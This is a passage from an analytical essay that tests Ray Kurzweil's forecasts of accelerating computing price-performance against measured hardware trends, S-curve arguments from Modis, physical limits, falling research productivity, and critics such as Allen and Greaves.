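| 2023 | AMD RX 7600 ($270) | 32-bit | 7.9 × 10¹³ | 140 |
| 2023 | Google TPU v5e (about $4,730) | 8-bit | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 130 |
| 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090 | 16-bit, matrices only | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 52 |
| 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit, matrices only | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 26 |
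| 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit, matrices with many zeros | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 13 |
| 2025 | Nvidia H100 ($26,000) | 8-bit | 7.7 × 10¹³ | 660 |
| 2025 | Google TPU v6e | 16-bit | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 220 |
| 2025 | Google TPU v6e | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 110 |

A single graphics card from 2023 falls short of Kurzweil's curve by a factor of 210 or 13, depending on which operations we count. The factor of 13 assumes that the chip skips half the multiplications because they involve zeros. None of these chips reaches the curve at any precision.

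The generous count is partly justified, since AI companies want to buy low-precision arithmetic. But it makes recent machines look better against old ones, which added and multiplied numbers of many digits. Engineers can also make this gain only a few times, since going from 32 bits to 4 multiplies the count by about eight and leaves hardly any bits to remove.

By 2026 Kurzweil's curve has more than doubled again, to 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If the best chips have improved since 2025 at the average rate Epoch AI measures, they fall short of the curve by a factor of about 160 at 8-bit precision and 330 at 16-bit precision.

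### The measured trend

Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Kurzweil's 2005 curve had that doubling time in about 1970. By the mid-2020s, the curve rises by nearly 120% a year, so the ratio of its performance per dollar to the actual figure grows by almost half every year.

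Three years is a short period, and progress was uneven. Price-performance grew 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for annual growth is 36% to 66%, and even the top of that range is far below the growth rate of Kurzweil's curve.

Longer series don't support Kurzweil's curve either. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an earlier study of graphics processing units (GPUs), found a doubling time of 2.46 years overall and 2.07 years for the models used in machine learning. AI Impacts reports that in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. According to Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, the 2.3-year doubling time applies to a chip's speed at a fixed 16 bits,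 and new number formats and circuits built for matrices brought further gains.

The LessWrong post acknowledges the slower estimates but still defends the upward-bending curve. It argues that a doubling time of two or three years describes only the GPU, a single paradigm with its own S-curve, and that a forecaster who assumed plain exponential growth at any time in the past century would have predicted too little improvement. The post expects roughly a thousandfold improvement between 2023 and 2030 if the old curve holds, and about tenfold if growth is only exponential.

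This is a good test because it has a date. At 49% a year, the improvement by 2030 would be about sixteenfold. A new paradigm could still arrive, but the measurements already include one change of hardware. *122 Years of Moore's Law Tesla AI Update* (2021), by the investor Steve Jurvetson, extends Kurzweil's chart and describes a shift from ordinary processors to GPUs and then to chips designed only for neural networks. Epoch AI's 49% average already includes such chips from Google and Amazon.

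### How far to trust the points on the chart

These comparisons mix different kinds of prices. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil's series ends with Google's TPU v5e, which Google rented out but did not sell. The LessWrong author estimated its price from rental rates and other sources, which suggested between $3,000 and $6,000. For Google's chips, Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but for Nvidia's it uses what customers pay, including Nvidia's large profit margin. This makes Google's chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

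A chip is also only part of a computer. In late 2005, an Intel Pentium 4 processor cost $218 and the Dell computer containing it cost $809. At those prices, a series that switches from whole computers to bare chips shows an almost fourfold rise in computing per dollar without any technical progress. The usual charts leave out electricity and cooling, which add to the cost of modern hardware.

The speeds are mostly theoretical maximums from manufacturers' specification sheets. Memory, software and the connections between chips determine how much of that speed a program gets. The fastest circuits on an AI chip also do little except multiply matrices, whereas an older computer's processor ran any program at or near its rated speed.

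Finally, Kurzweil plots the best machine available at each date. This is a sensible way to find the frontier, but a line of records can never fall. Most buyers also do worse than the record. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, while a dollar spent on the best chip bought 3.6 trillion.

Errors of this size are hard to see on a chart that covers more than a century. On Jurvetson's version, performance per dollar improves by a factor of 10¹⁹, and each mark on the vertical axis is a hundredfold step. Kurzweil's shortfall in 2023 would fit inside one step. The LessWrong author could therefore add the RX 7600 to the old chart and find it still on trend, although it is 140 times below the published formula. The chart is good evidence that computing has become enormously cheaper, but it doesn't show whether the growth rate is still rising.

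### Was growth smooth before 2005?

In the 2009 interview, Kurzweil described a "smooth progression for 110 years" that the Depression and two world wars did not affect. The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, provides an independent check. He collected 253 devices, from pencil and paper and the abacus to the personal computers of 2006, and estimated how many standard computations each could do and at what cost. He then fitted a separate growth rate to each decade after 1945. His rates convert into these doubling times:

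| Period | Doubling time in Nordhaus's data | Doubling time on Kurzweil's 2005 curve, mid-period |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1945 | no clear improvement | 3.1 years |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The largest change comes during the Second World War, and Nordhaus's best estimate for the break is 1944. Before then, the cost of computing fell by 0.6% a year in this analysis, with a margin of error that includes no change at all. Comparing typical machines from each era gives a modest gain of about 3% a year. Mechanical calculators had achieved so little that, in a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan in four rounds out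 of five.

Progress after 1945 was always fast, but it didn't speed up steadily. It slowed for three decades, then surged with the personal computer. Kurzweil can fairly point out that growth was much faster after 1980 than before, at 64% a year against 37% on Nordhaus's logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year is about 40% on the same scale. The two series measure different things, but together they show no sign that the rate has kept rising since 2006.

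Both men's data are weakest for the years before the war. Nordhaus considered only 12 of the 32 pre-1940 technologies he found information on reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. He also had to change his measure as computers changed, from the time a machine takes to add two numbers to modern tests that include chess and weather models. Addition speed alone grew at nearly the same rate as his full index between 1900 and 1978, which makes it less suspicious that he switched away from addition in about 1944, the year of the break. As another check, he had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a modern Dell, which came out 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil, against 410 billion in the index.

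Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) give Kurzweil more support in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They studied six series of record-setting performance, covering data storage, transmission and computing speed, each measured with and without cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant exponential rate in all six, because doubling times had become shorter, as Kurzweil said in 2005.

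They could not establish which faster curve was right, because the differences in fit were too small. A hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential, and a slow exponential followed by a fast one all fit the data. The pair of exponentials fitted better than the hyperbola in five of the six series after they had allowed for its extra parameters, while the double exponential fitted worse than the hyperbola in four. Despite the similar fits, the forecasts "diverge wildly" after the data end.

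Nordhaus's break in 1944 suggests why the two-part fit and the double exponential matched the data almost equally well. On a chart of the whole century, decades of little progress followed by decades of fast progress look much like a line that keeps bending upward. The difference shows only later, because the doubling time stays the same after a single break but keeps shrinking on Kurzweil's curve. Nagy and colleagues distrusted the two-part fit as a forecasting tool, since a trend that has changed once can change again. So far, though, its prediction of steady growth has been more accurate than the double exponential.

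### The straight line of 2024

Kurzweil himself now describes steady exponential growth. The main chart in the introduction to *The Singularity Is Nearer* covers 1939 to 2023, and he calls the trend "a roughly straight line" on its logarithmic scale. In the Science Friday interview, he called it "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". A straight line on that scale means a constant doubling time, whereas in the 2005 formula the doubling time keeps shrinking.

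His figures support the new description. He writes that the amount of computing a dollar buys, after inflation, grew about 11,200-fold in the eighteen years after the 2005 book came out, which fits his doubling time of sixteen months. The 2005 curve required a 220,000-fold improvement over that period, about twenty times what he reports. He puts the improvement since 1939 at 75 quadrillionfold, or one doubling every eighteen months. The starting and finishing speeds he gives in the interview imply only 19 quadrillionfold, but that lengthens the doubling time by less than a month.

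The choice of 1939 as a starting point also matters, because it leaves out the slow decades that had made the older line bend. According to a note on the chart, it includes only programmable computers so that the machines are comparable, which is reasonable. The note also says the trend goes back at least to the 1880s, but it can't have had the same slope that far back. Extending the line back from 1939 with a doubling every eighteen months implies that $1,000 in 1890 bought one calculation every several tens of thousands of years. Yet in a government test in 1889, Herman Hollerith's tabulating machine counted a punched card every two seconds.

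Neither the introduction nor the interview mentions that the curve has changed shape, and the introduction says that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". *Halfway to the Singularity* describes the data in the book's appendix as a detailed list of the leading machines since 1939. Readers can work out the shortfall from that data, but the essay finds no new numerical forecast of price-performance to replace the old one.

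The next table projects forward from Kurzweil's figure of 1.35 × 10¹⁴ cps in 2023, once at his doubling time and once at Epoch AI's.

| What $1,000 buys | 2005 curve | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ cps (one brain, on the 2005 estimate) | 2023 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 10²¹ cps (one brain for a cent) | 2037 | 2053 | 2062 |
| 10²⁶ cps (ten billion brains) | 2049 | 2076 | 2090 |

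The last row matters most for the singularity, because Kurzweil's 2005 book based its date of 2045 on $1,000 buying 10²⁶ cps. On his straight line, $1,000 buys around 10¹⁹ cps in 2045, about one eight-millionth as much. A trillion dollars of new machines that year would then add roughly 125 times the capacity of all human brains, compared with a billion times in the original argument. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives 10¹⁹ as the most that computing might reach by 2045 and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ as much more likely.

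Kurzweil could still defend 2045 with different figures. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ cps, his lower 2024 estimate, then expanding intelligence a millionfold requires 10²⁰ cps per person, which would cost about $8,000 in 2045 on the straight-line trend. But that brain estimate is a hundred times lower than the one he started with, and the expansion is a thousand times smaller. With his original figures, his own trend puts the singularity three decades later.

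The forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is much less affected. Even on the older brain estimate, the straight line is only about two years late, and on the newer one, $1,000 already bought enough hardware in 2023. In the interview, Kurzweil put the requirement even lower, at about a trillion calculations per second, but didn't make clear whether he meant in total or per dollar. AI companies can also spend far more than $1,000. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Most of the growth has come from higher spending, and only a minor part from cheaper computation.

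## Will the exponential trends reach a limit first?

Anything that keeps doubling eventually uses up what it depends on, and critics expect the same of computing. Kurzweil calls this the criticism from Malthus, after Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its food supply. Kurzweil's own example is rabbits in Australia, which multiplied exponentially until the land could not feed any more of them. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an online appendix to a book, compares the trend in computing to a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles extremely fast until the uranium runs out or the explosion blows it apart.

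People have wrongly assumed before that a growth trend would continue without limit. The philosopher David Thorstad gives a well-known example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). A 1960 model fitted hyperbolic growth to world population and predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. By 2019, the United Nations expected population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Kurzweil replies that a new paradigm takes over whenever an old one reaches its limit, and that the laws of physics allow computers vastly more powerful than all human brains combined.

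### One paradigm after another

In the chapter that Alan reproduces, Kurzweil expects engineers to stop shrinking the transistors on flat chips by about 2025. He doesn't think this matters, because computing has already changed paradigm four times. His candidate for the sixth paradigm is three-dimensional circuits that assemble themselves from molecules.

The history does show that a trend can outlast the technique behind it. Someone who correctly worked out the limits of the vacuum tube in 1950 would have been wrong to apply them to computing as a whole. But four changes of technique are a small sample, and we can't tell from them how long the fifth will take or how much it will cost. More than twenty years later, the industry still prints integrated circuits on silicon. Manufacturers have taken a step toward three-dimensional computing by stacking memory chips and joining processors together,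 but the circuits don't assemble themselves.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) show mathematically in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* why a series of S-curves can look like steady exponential growth. They multiply k logistic curves, each representing one component technology, with midpoints evenly spaced in time. Before the first midpoint, the product grows like eᵏˣ, where x is time. Once j components have levelled off, the growth rate is roughly k − j. With five components, the rate falls from 5 to 1 in steps of 1, and growth stops after the last midpoint. The rate stays constant only if a new component joins every time an old one levels off.

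Their model describes technologies that build on one another, whereas Kurzweil's paradigms mostly replace one another. Growth in both cases depends on a supply of new inventions. A century of exponential growth in computing shows that inventions have come fast enough to sustain it so far, and extending the trend line assumes that they will continue to.

### How far away is the physical ceiling?

Kurzweil estimates the limit for a one-kilogram computer, which contains about 10²⁵ atoms. He calculates that it could store 10²⁷ bits and change each of them 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of 10⁴² calculations per second (cps). By his figures, that is 10¹⁶ times the capacity of all human brains. Letting the machine run hot could multiply the total by up to 10⁸.

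The hot version comes close to a limit that the physicist Seth Lloyd derived from quantum mechanics. According to his paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, a system with energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to move from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. By E = mc², one kilogram of matter has about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy, which makes its limit 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Reaching that limit would mean using the machine's entire mass as energy for logic. Lloyd calls Moore's law a law of human ingenuity, not of nature, and says there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained".

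These calculations refute the claim that physics forbids computers as powerful as those Kurzweil predicts. By his count, $1,000 bought about 10¹⁴ cps in 2023, more than ninety doublings below the ceiling of 10⁴². But that ceiling applies only to a special kind of computer.

The difficulty is heat. Lloyd describes the physicist Rolf Landauer's finding that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine running at 10⁴² cps that erased just one bit per calculation, far fewer than a real chip does, would give off more than 16,000 times as much power as the Earth receives from the sun.

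The problem appears much sooner, by the mid-2040s, when Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. Even if it erased only one bit per calculation, a machine that fast would need nearly 290 kilowatts. A trillion dollars' worth of these machines would use almost ten times the 30 trillion watts that he expected the whole world to need in 2030.

Kurzweil's solution is reversible logic, which avoids erasing information and so avoids most of the heat. Lloyd notes that Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that reversible operations can carry out any computation, so the idea is sound in principle. But today's mainstream chips don't work this way. For the 2045 forecast to hold, engineers must develop reversible computers and mass-produce them at the right price within two decades, and we can't infer whether they will from how far away the physical limit is.

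### Modis's case for a nearby ceiling

Theodore Modis, whose milestone data Kurzweil used, thinks the ceiling is much closer. Modis argues that natural growth follows the logistic equation:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

X is the quantity that grows, M is its ceiling, t₀ is the time of the midpoint, and α sets how steep the curve is. X grows at a rate proportional both to its current size and to the room left below the ceiling. For example, rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly at first because there are few parents, and slowly at the end because little grass is left. Long before the midpoint, the equation is practically the same as the exponential M e^(α(t − t₀)).

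In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis then estimates how much growth remains when an exponential trend reaches its "knee", the point at which it starts to look explosive. He agrees that an exponential has no knee mathematically, so he defines it as the moment when the growth begins to affect society seriously. At 13% of the ceiling, the exponential is already 15% above the S-curve, and Modis thinks anyone would notice the difference, so a trend that still looks exponential must be below 13%. He also argues that something can't have a serious impact before it reaches about 10% of its final size, and compares it to a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat. He concludes that a trend at its knee has only seven- to tenfold growth left.

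Modis's 2012 chapter adds three examples that widen the range. He places the knee of US oil production in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses and cumulative output was 7% of its eventual total. He puts the knee for world population at 8% of its ceiling, and for transistors per chip at 11% to 13%. Even at 7%, the lowest figure, only 14-fold growth remains after the knee. Kurzweil's argument needs growth by many factors of ten, so if Modis is right, these trends can't produce a singularity by the middle of the century.

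The upper end of the range, 13%, means that at least sevenfold growth remains, which does not support the sceptic's case. Only the lower end, which rests on the comparison with a seedling, puts a maximum on future growth. But a technology's effect on society depends on what it can do now, not on what fraction that is of what it may do one day. On Modis's chart, chips were approaching a ceiling of at most about 25 billion transistors. Intel's Pentium, released in 1993, had 3.1 million, or about a hundredth of one percent of that. Yet Modis counts the internet, which spread on computers with chips like this one, as a milestone comparable to the invention of agriculture.

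Modis also answers Kurzweil's argument about successive paradigms. He accepts that a new S-curve often begins where an old one ends, but he says a larger S-curve contains the whole series. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In his model, the component curves are longest and tallest around the middle of the large one and shorter towards both ends, so the length of product cycles should show how far the whole process has gone. If products change three times as often as they used to, the technology behind them is about 87% exhausted.

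Kurzweil also believes in a final ceiling, so the existence of a larger curve is no objection to him. Modis would have to locate that ceiling, and his rule works only for someone who already knows whether the longest cycle has passed. The table he uses is symmetrical, so cycles at 30% of the maximum length can mean that a technology is 87% exhausted or only 13% developed. For example, Modis took Windows XP, which went a little over five years without a successor, as the midpoint of Microsoft Windows' growth, which he expected to end in the late 2020s. Windows 10 then lasted more than six years before Windows 11 replaced it, so XP was not the longest cycle.

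### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

The logistic equation shows why a ceiling is hard to find. When growth has reached a share p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher than the S-curve by a fraction p/(1 − p).

| Share of ceiling reached | How far the exponential is above the S-curve | Growth left before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000-fold |
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold |
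| 10% | 11% | 10-fold |
| 20% | 25% | 5-fold |
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold |

When a trend has reached 1% of its ceiling, a forecaster would need measurements accurate to better than 1% to detect any bending. Historical computing data are far less accurate. Nordhaus found that estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three, and an S-curve falls a factor of three below its exponential only after reaching two-thirds of its ceiling. Averaging over many machines helps, but it can't reveal a bend much smaller than the errors they share.

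There is also little time to act on the warning. If a technology doubles every two years at first, it takes about seven years to go from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, and only another thirteen to reach 90%. According to *Beyond S-curves* (2022), a paper on technology forecasting, early fits are too uncertain to use, and most of the development has already happened by the time a fit is reliable.

Statistical tests confirm that early data can leave the limit of growth very uncertain. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from early and middle data and got an "extremely wide confidence region". *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) fitted an epidemic model to Spain's Covid-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past well, but its 95% range for the future included both a flattening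 curve and continued exponential growth. It gave only a 26% chance that the epidemic would peak under the existing lockdown. The peak came about three weeks later, after the government had tightened the rules. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free artificial data, and the forecasts still spread widely.

A fit that looks precise can still mislead if growth later follows a different curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) gives the example of a new product whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If ordinary buyers behave differently, early sales carry no information about the eventual size of the market. A logistic curve fitted to those sales still produces a ceiling, because the equation always has one.

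The errors also tend to go in one direction. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens "as early and as low" as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. In a recent example, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading AI models released up to November 2025, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half of the time. The fitted curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, and a logistic curve can double only once more after its midpoint. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critical reanalysis of METR's data, describes METR's chart as still showing an exponential increase when it ended with the Claude Mythos model in May 2026.

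Ge and colleagues wrote that data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau. This uncertainty applies to the S-curve as well as the exponential. They aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and did not claim to have found the true ceiling.

### How Modis's own curves turned out

Modis's 2012 chapter includes forecasts specific enough to check. The outcomes for internet use and GDP are rounded.

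| Quantity | Modis's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | At most 8 times the 2012 level, with a ceiling by the late 2020s | 114 billion in 2022, about 37 times as many as Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 |
| Internet users, US | Ceiling of 72% of the population, already reached | More than 90% |
| Internet users, EU | Little more than 67% | About 90% |
| Internet users, rest of the world | From 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years | More than 60% |
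| US GDP | Growth slows progressively from 2013 | About 2.4% a year from 2013 to 2024, against 1.8% in the previous twelve years |

Modis's transistor forecast failed most clearly, because transistor counts have far exceeded his S-curve. He had forced the curve to reach a ceiling by the late 2020s and called this a conservative choice. Thorstad cites a count of 114 billion for an Apple chip made of two joined pieces of silicon, but even one piece has 18 times as many transistors as Poulson. Thorstad's starting figure is 3,500 transistors in 1972, so the count doubled about 25 times in fifty years, which matches the two-year pace of Moore's law. Price-performance, by contrast, has grown more slowly than Kurzweil's 2005 curve.

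Modis allowed for another wave of internet growth in poorer countries after a lull of about a decade, but his 72% ceiling for the United States was still wrong, because use there continued to rise. He was partly right about GDP. The American economy has grown more slowly since 2000 than in the decades after the Second World War, so a single exponential fits the long record badly. But the further slowdown he expected after 2013 did not happen.

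S-curves can also give good forecasts. Modis fitted one to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 and predicted that they would level off at 2.3% of all deaths. They levelled off at about that share by 1995, then fell as treatment improved. His oil example was less successful. If total output to date follows an S-curve, yearly production keeps falling after the midpoint, but in 2018 fracking lifted US oil production above its 1970 peak, and later to new records. A new technique had started a new wave of growth, as we would expect from Kurzweil's account of paradigms.

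Modis's failures don't show that Kurzweil's exponentials will continue. Both men fit a curve to the past and extend it into the future, and the choice of curve determines most of the answer. For example, when Modis fit a curve to twentieth-century data on world population, it leveled off at around ten billion people. When he used data for the past two thousand years, it reached a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, more than a hundred times as high, in about the year 2700.

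### The rising cost of progress

A trend can also slow long before it reaches a physical limit, because each step takes more resources than the last. This version of the objection has stronger evidence. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

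In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) collected the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. They divided it by the average income of male college graduates in the United States to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity, meaning progress per researcher, therefore halved about every ten years.

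The factor depends on whose research is counted. It is 8 under the narrowest count of relevant spending and 352 if only Intel and AMD are counted. The last figure is misleading because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. But every measure shows a large decline, and Bloom and colleagues find the same pattern in crop yields, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

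Kurzweil could reply that his theory already includes growing resources. But in his equations, constant resources are enough for exponential growth, and exponentially growing resources produce double exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues found that exponentially growing resources produced only exponential growth, which contradicts the form of his law, at least for the number of transistors on a chip.

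If research productivity keeps falling at its past rate, maintaining Moore's law's two-year doubling from 2014 to 2045 would require about eight times as much research effort. That is a large increase, but the industry managed one more than twice as large over the previous 43 years, so the figures don't show that Moore's law is about to become unaffordable. The trend will last as long as somebody is willing to pay for the research, so extending it to 2045 is an economic forecast rather than an application of a law of technology.

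Thorstad uses these findings to argue against a different idea, that AI systems will improve themselves until they far exceed human intelligence. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest take longer to catch, however good the angler is. A small decline in productivity becomes a large one over many rounds of self-improvement. He sees no reason to expect AI systems doing research to avoid this decline, since they would face the same shrinking supply of easy discoveries as human researchers.

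One reply is that AI would also increase the number of researchers. Thorstad acknowledges that models of explosive growth by Tom Davidson and David Roodman already include diminishing returns. The figures from Bloom and colleagues show how growth could accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. Chip density doubled about 21 times while the necessary research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling required only about 14% more effort than the one before. If AI systems did the research, and twice the computing power meant twice as many of them, the supply of researchers would grow much faster than the effort required.

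Falling research productivity alone doesn't rule out a runaway process. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is a stronger objection. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chip progress depends on mines, power stations and factories as well as ideas, and factories take time to build however many digital researchers there are. The dispute therefore depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. We can't tell that from the history of Moore's law, because people did that research.

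### Money, electricity and memory

Spending will probably limit AI's exponential growth before physics does. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models is growing fivefold a year, and the cost of training is growing 3.5-fold. At that rate, a company that now spends $1 billion on a training run would spend more than $500 billion on one in five years. In eight years, a run would cost over $22 trillion, most of the current annual output of the United States, so costs can't grow this fast for another decade. If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving by 49% a year, training computing would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold.

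Electricity sets a similar limit. To keep power use steady while computing grows fivefold a year, chips would have to do five times as much work per joule every year, far faster than they have ever improved. Data centres must therefore draw more power, and new power stations and grid connections take years to build. Memory can also run short. From late 2025, AI data centres bought so much of the supply that memory prices rose steeply for everyone else.

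These limits affect Kurzweil's argument differently, through the price of computing. His assumption that the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computation by the early 2030s looks safe, since technology companies already put hundreds of billions a year into data centres. But his 2045 date depends on how much computing $1,000 will buy. When customers compete for scarce chips, memory and power, higher spending pushes prices up, and $1,000 buys less computing than the chips' technical progress would suggest.

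## Does more computing power lead to human-level intelligence?

A trend in chip prices can't show that anyone will know how to write a program with human-level intelligence, so a critic can accept all of Kurzweil's hardware figures and still object. Kurzweil expected brain research to supply the software, but he acknowledged in an interview with Edge that this part of his forecast was "more controversial" than the hardware part.

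### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. They treat the law of accelerating returns as a summary of past progress, not a physical law. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post with long extracts from both sides, quotes their remark that such laws "work until they don't". They argue that a singularity around 2045 would require software to advance along with processors and memory, because running existing programs faster isn't enough. Someone would have to write far more capable programs, and Allen and Greaves think this requires a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers have barely begun to acquire.

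AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* identifies three possible routes in Allen and Greaves's essay to the software needed for human-level intelligence. Scientists could come to understand the brain in detail, engineers could duplicate a brain, or AI researchers could build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expect none of these to succeed by 2045.

Their case against the first route rests on what they call the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make the next advance. A memory chip contains billions of identical transistors, but evolution has refined each circuit in the brain separately, so scientists keep finding new variation as they look more closely. Breakthroughs also arrive irregularly. In a passage reprinted in the reading notes *Existential risk from AI*,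 the two men describe "unpredictable flashes of insight" between long periods of slow laboratory work.

They thought duplication fails because a copy of the parts doesn't explain how the parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their example of a programmer who couldn't simulate a bird in flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone. On building intelligence from scratch, they saw no exponential improvement in AI research and thought the complexity brake applied there too.

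AI Impacts points out that the essay gives no measurements. Without knowing both the speed of progress and the distance to the goal, a reader can't tell whether slow progress will get there in 34 years. Complexity can also stop slowing progress. The economist Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, extends the idea to cancer and macroeconomics, but one of his readers replied that the world looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it.

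Oren Etzioni, who ran the AI institute that Allen founded, still warned against such forecasts in 2019. "If we extrapolate exponentials, we can be exponentially wrong," he said, according to Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?* (2019).

### Does better software answer the objection?

Kurzweil wrote his 2005 book partly to answer critics who thought software was "stuck in the mud", and in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) he complained that Allen had apparently not read it. His best-known evidence that software is improving comes from linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest production schedule for a factory.

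Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert in Berlin, found that a standard production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about one minute, 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Over those fifteen years, the hardware doubled in speed every eighteen months and the algorithms about every twelve.

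The example refutes the claim that software never improves, but it is an unusually favourable case. Methods for sorting a list have improved far less, because one that John von Neumann described in 1945 already came close to the minimum number of comparisons that any comparison-based method needs. In speech recognition and translation, quality matters as much as speed, so progress is hard to measure with a single number.

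The example also doesn't answer Allen and Greaves's question, which was where a program would come from when nobody knew how to write even a slow one. In 1988, mathematicians already knew exactly what counted as a solution to Grötschel's problem and had a program that would eventually find it.

### The genome argument

Kurzweil also replies that the brain is simpler than it looks. He made this case at a conference in 2010, and Myers quotes a press account of his calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. The human genome has three billion base pairs, each worth two bits, or about 800 million bytes in total. Much of it is repetitive, so it compresses to about 50 million bytes. About half of that concerns the brain, leaving 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code.

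In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, an earlier reply to Lanier, Kurzweil estimated that a description of the brain's connections would hold a million times as much information as the genome. He attributes the difference to repetition and self-organization. By his account, the cerebellum repeats one module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. He concludes that Allen and Greaves must be wrong to call every circuit unique, because the genome couldn't hold that many separate designs.

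Part of this is sound. Information theorists define the complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. If K stands for that length, then, apart from a small constant,

K(brain at birth) ≤ K(genome) + K(everything else that development uses)

The last term covers the egg cell's machinery, the womb and the laws of chemistry. Kurzweil assumes it is small, which is plausible because neither the womb nor the laws of chemistry contain a wiring diagram of the brain.

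Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, objects that development keeps adding information. He compares the genome to an Intel processor, whose transistor count doesn't limit the size of the software written for it later. A perfect copy of the processor would not include the video game *Halo*. The comparison fits an adult brain, with its decades of experience, better than a newborn's. But the neurologist Steven Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), questions whether a finished design exists before experience begins. The visual cortex needs visual input to organize itself, and the language areas need exposure to language. He also doubts that the repeated modules are interchangeable, because each has its own meaningful pattern of connections.

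Kurzweil accepts that learning adds a great deal of information, and replies that AI systems can learn too. This limits his claim to the size of the initial design. But even if his figure of 25 million bytes is exactly right, we can't infer from it how hard that design is to discover or understand.

Evolution needed billions of years of trial and error to arrive at the genome, and the genome's compressed size doesn't show how much searching that took. For comparison, the product of two secret 300-digit primes fits in about 250 bytes and completely determines both primes, so in Kurzweil's sense the primes contain no additional information. Yet no known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a practical amount of time.

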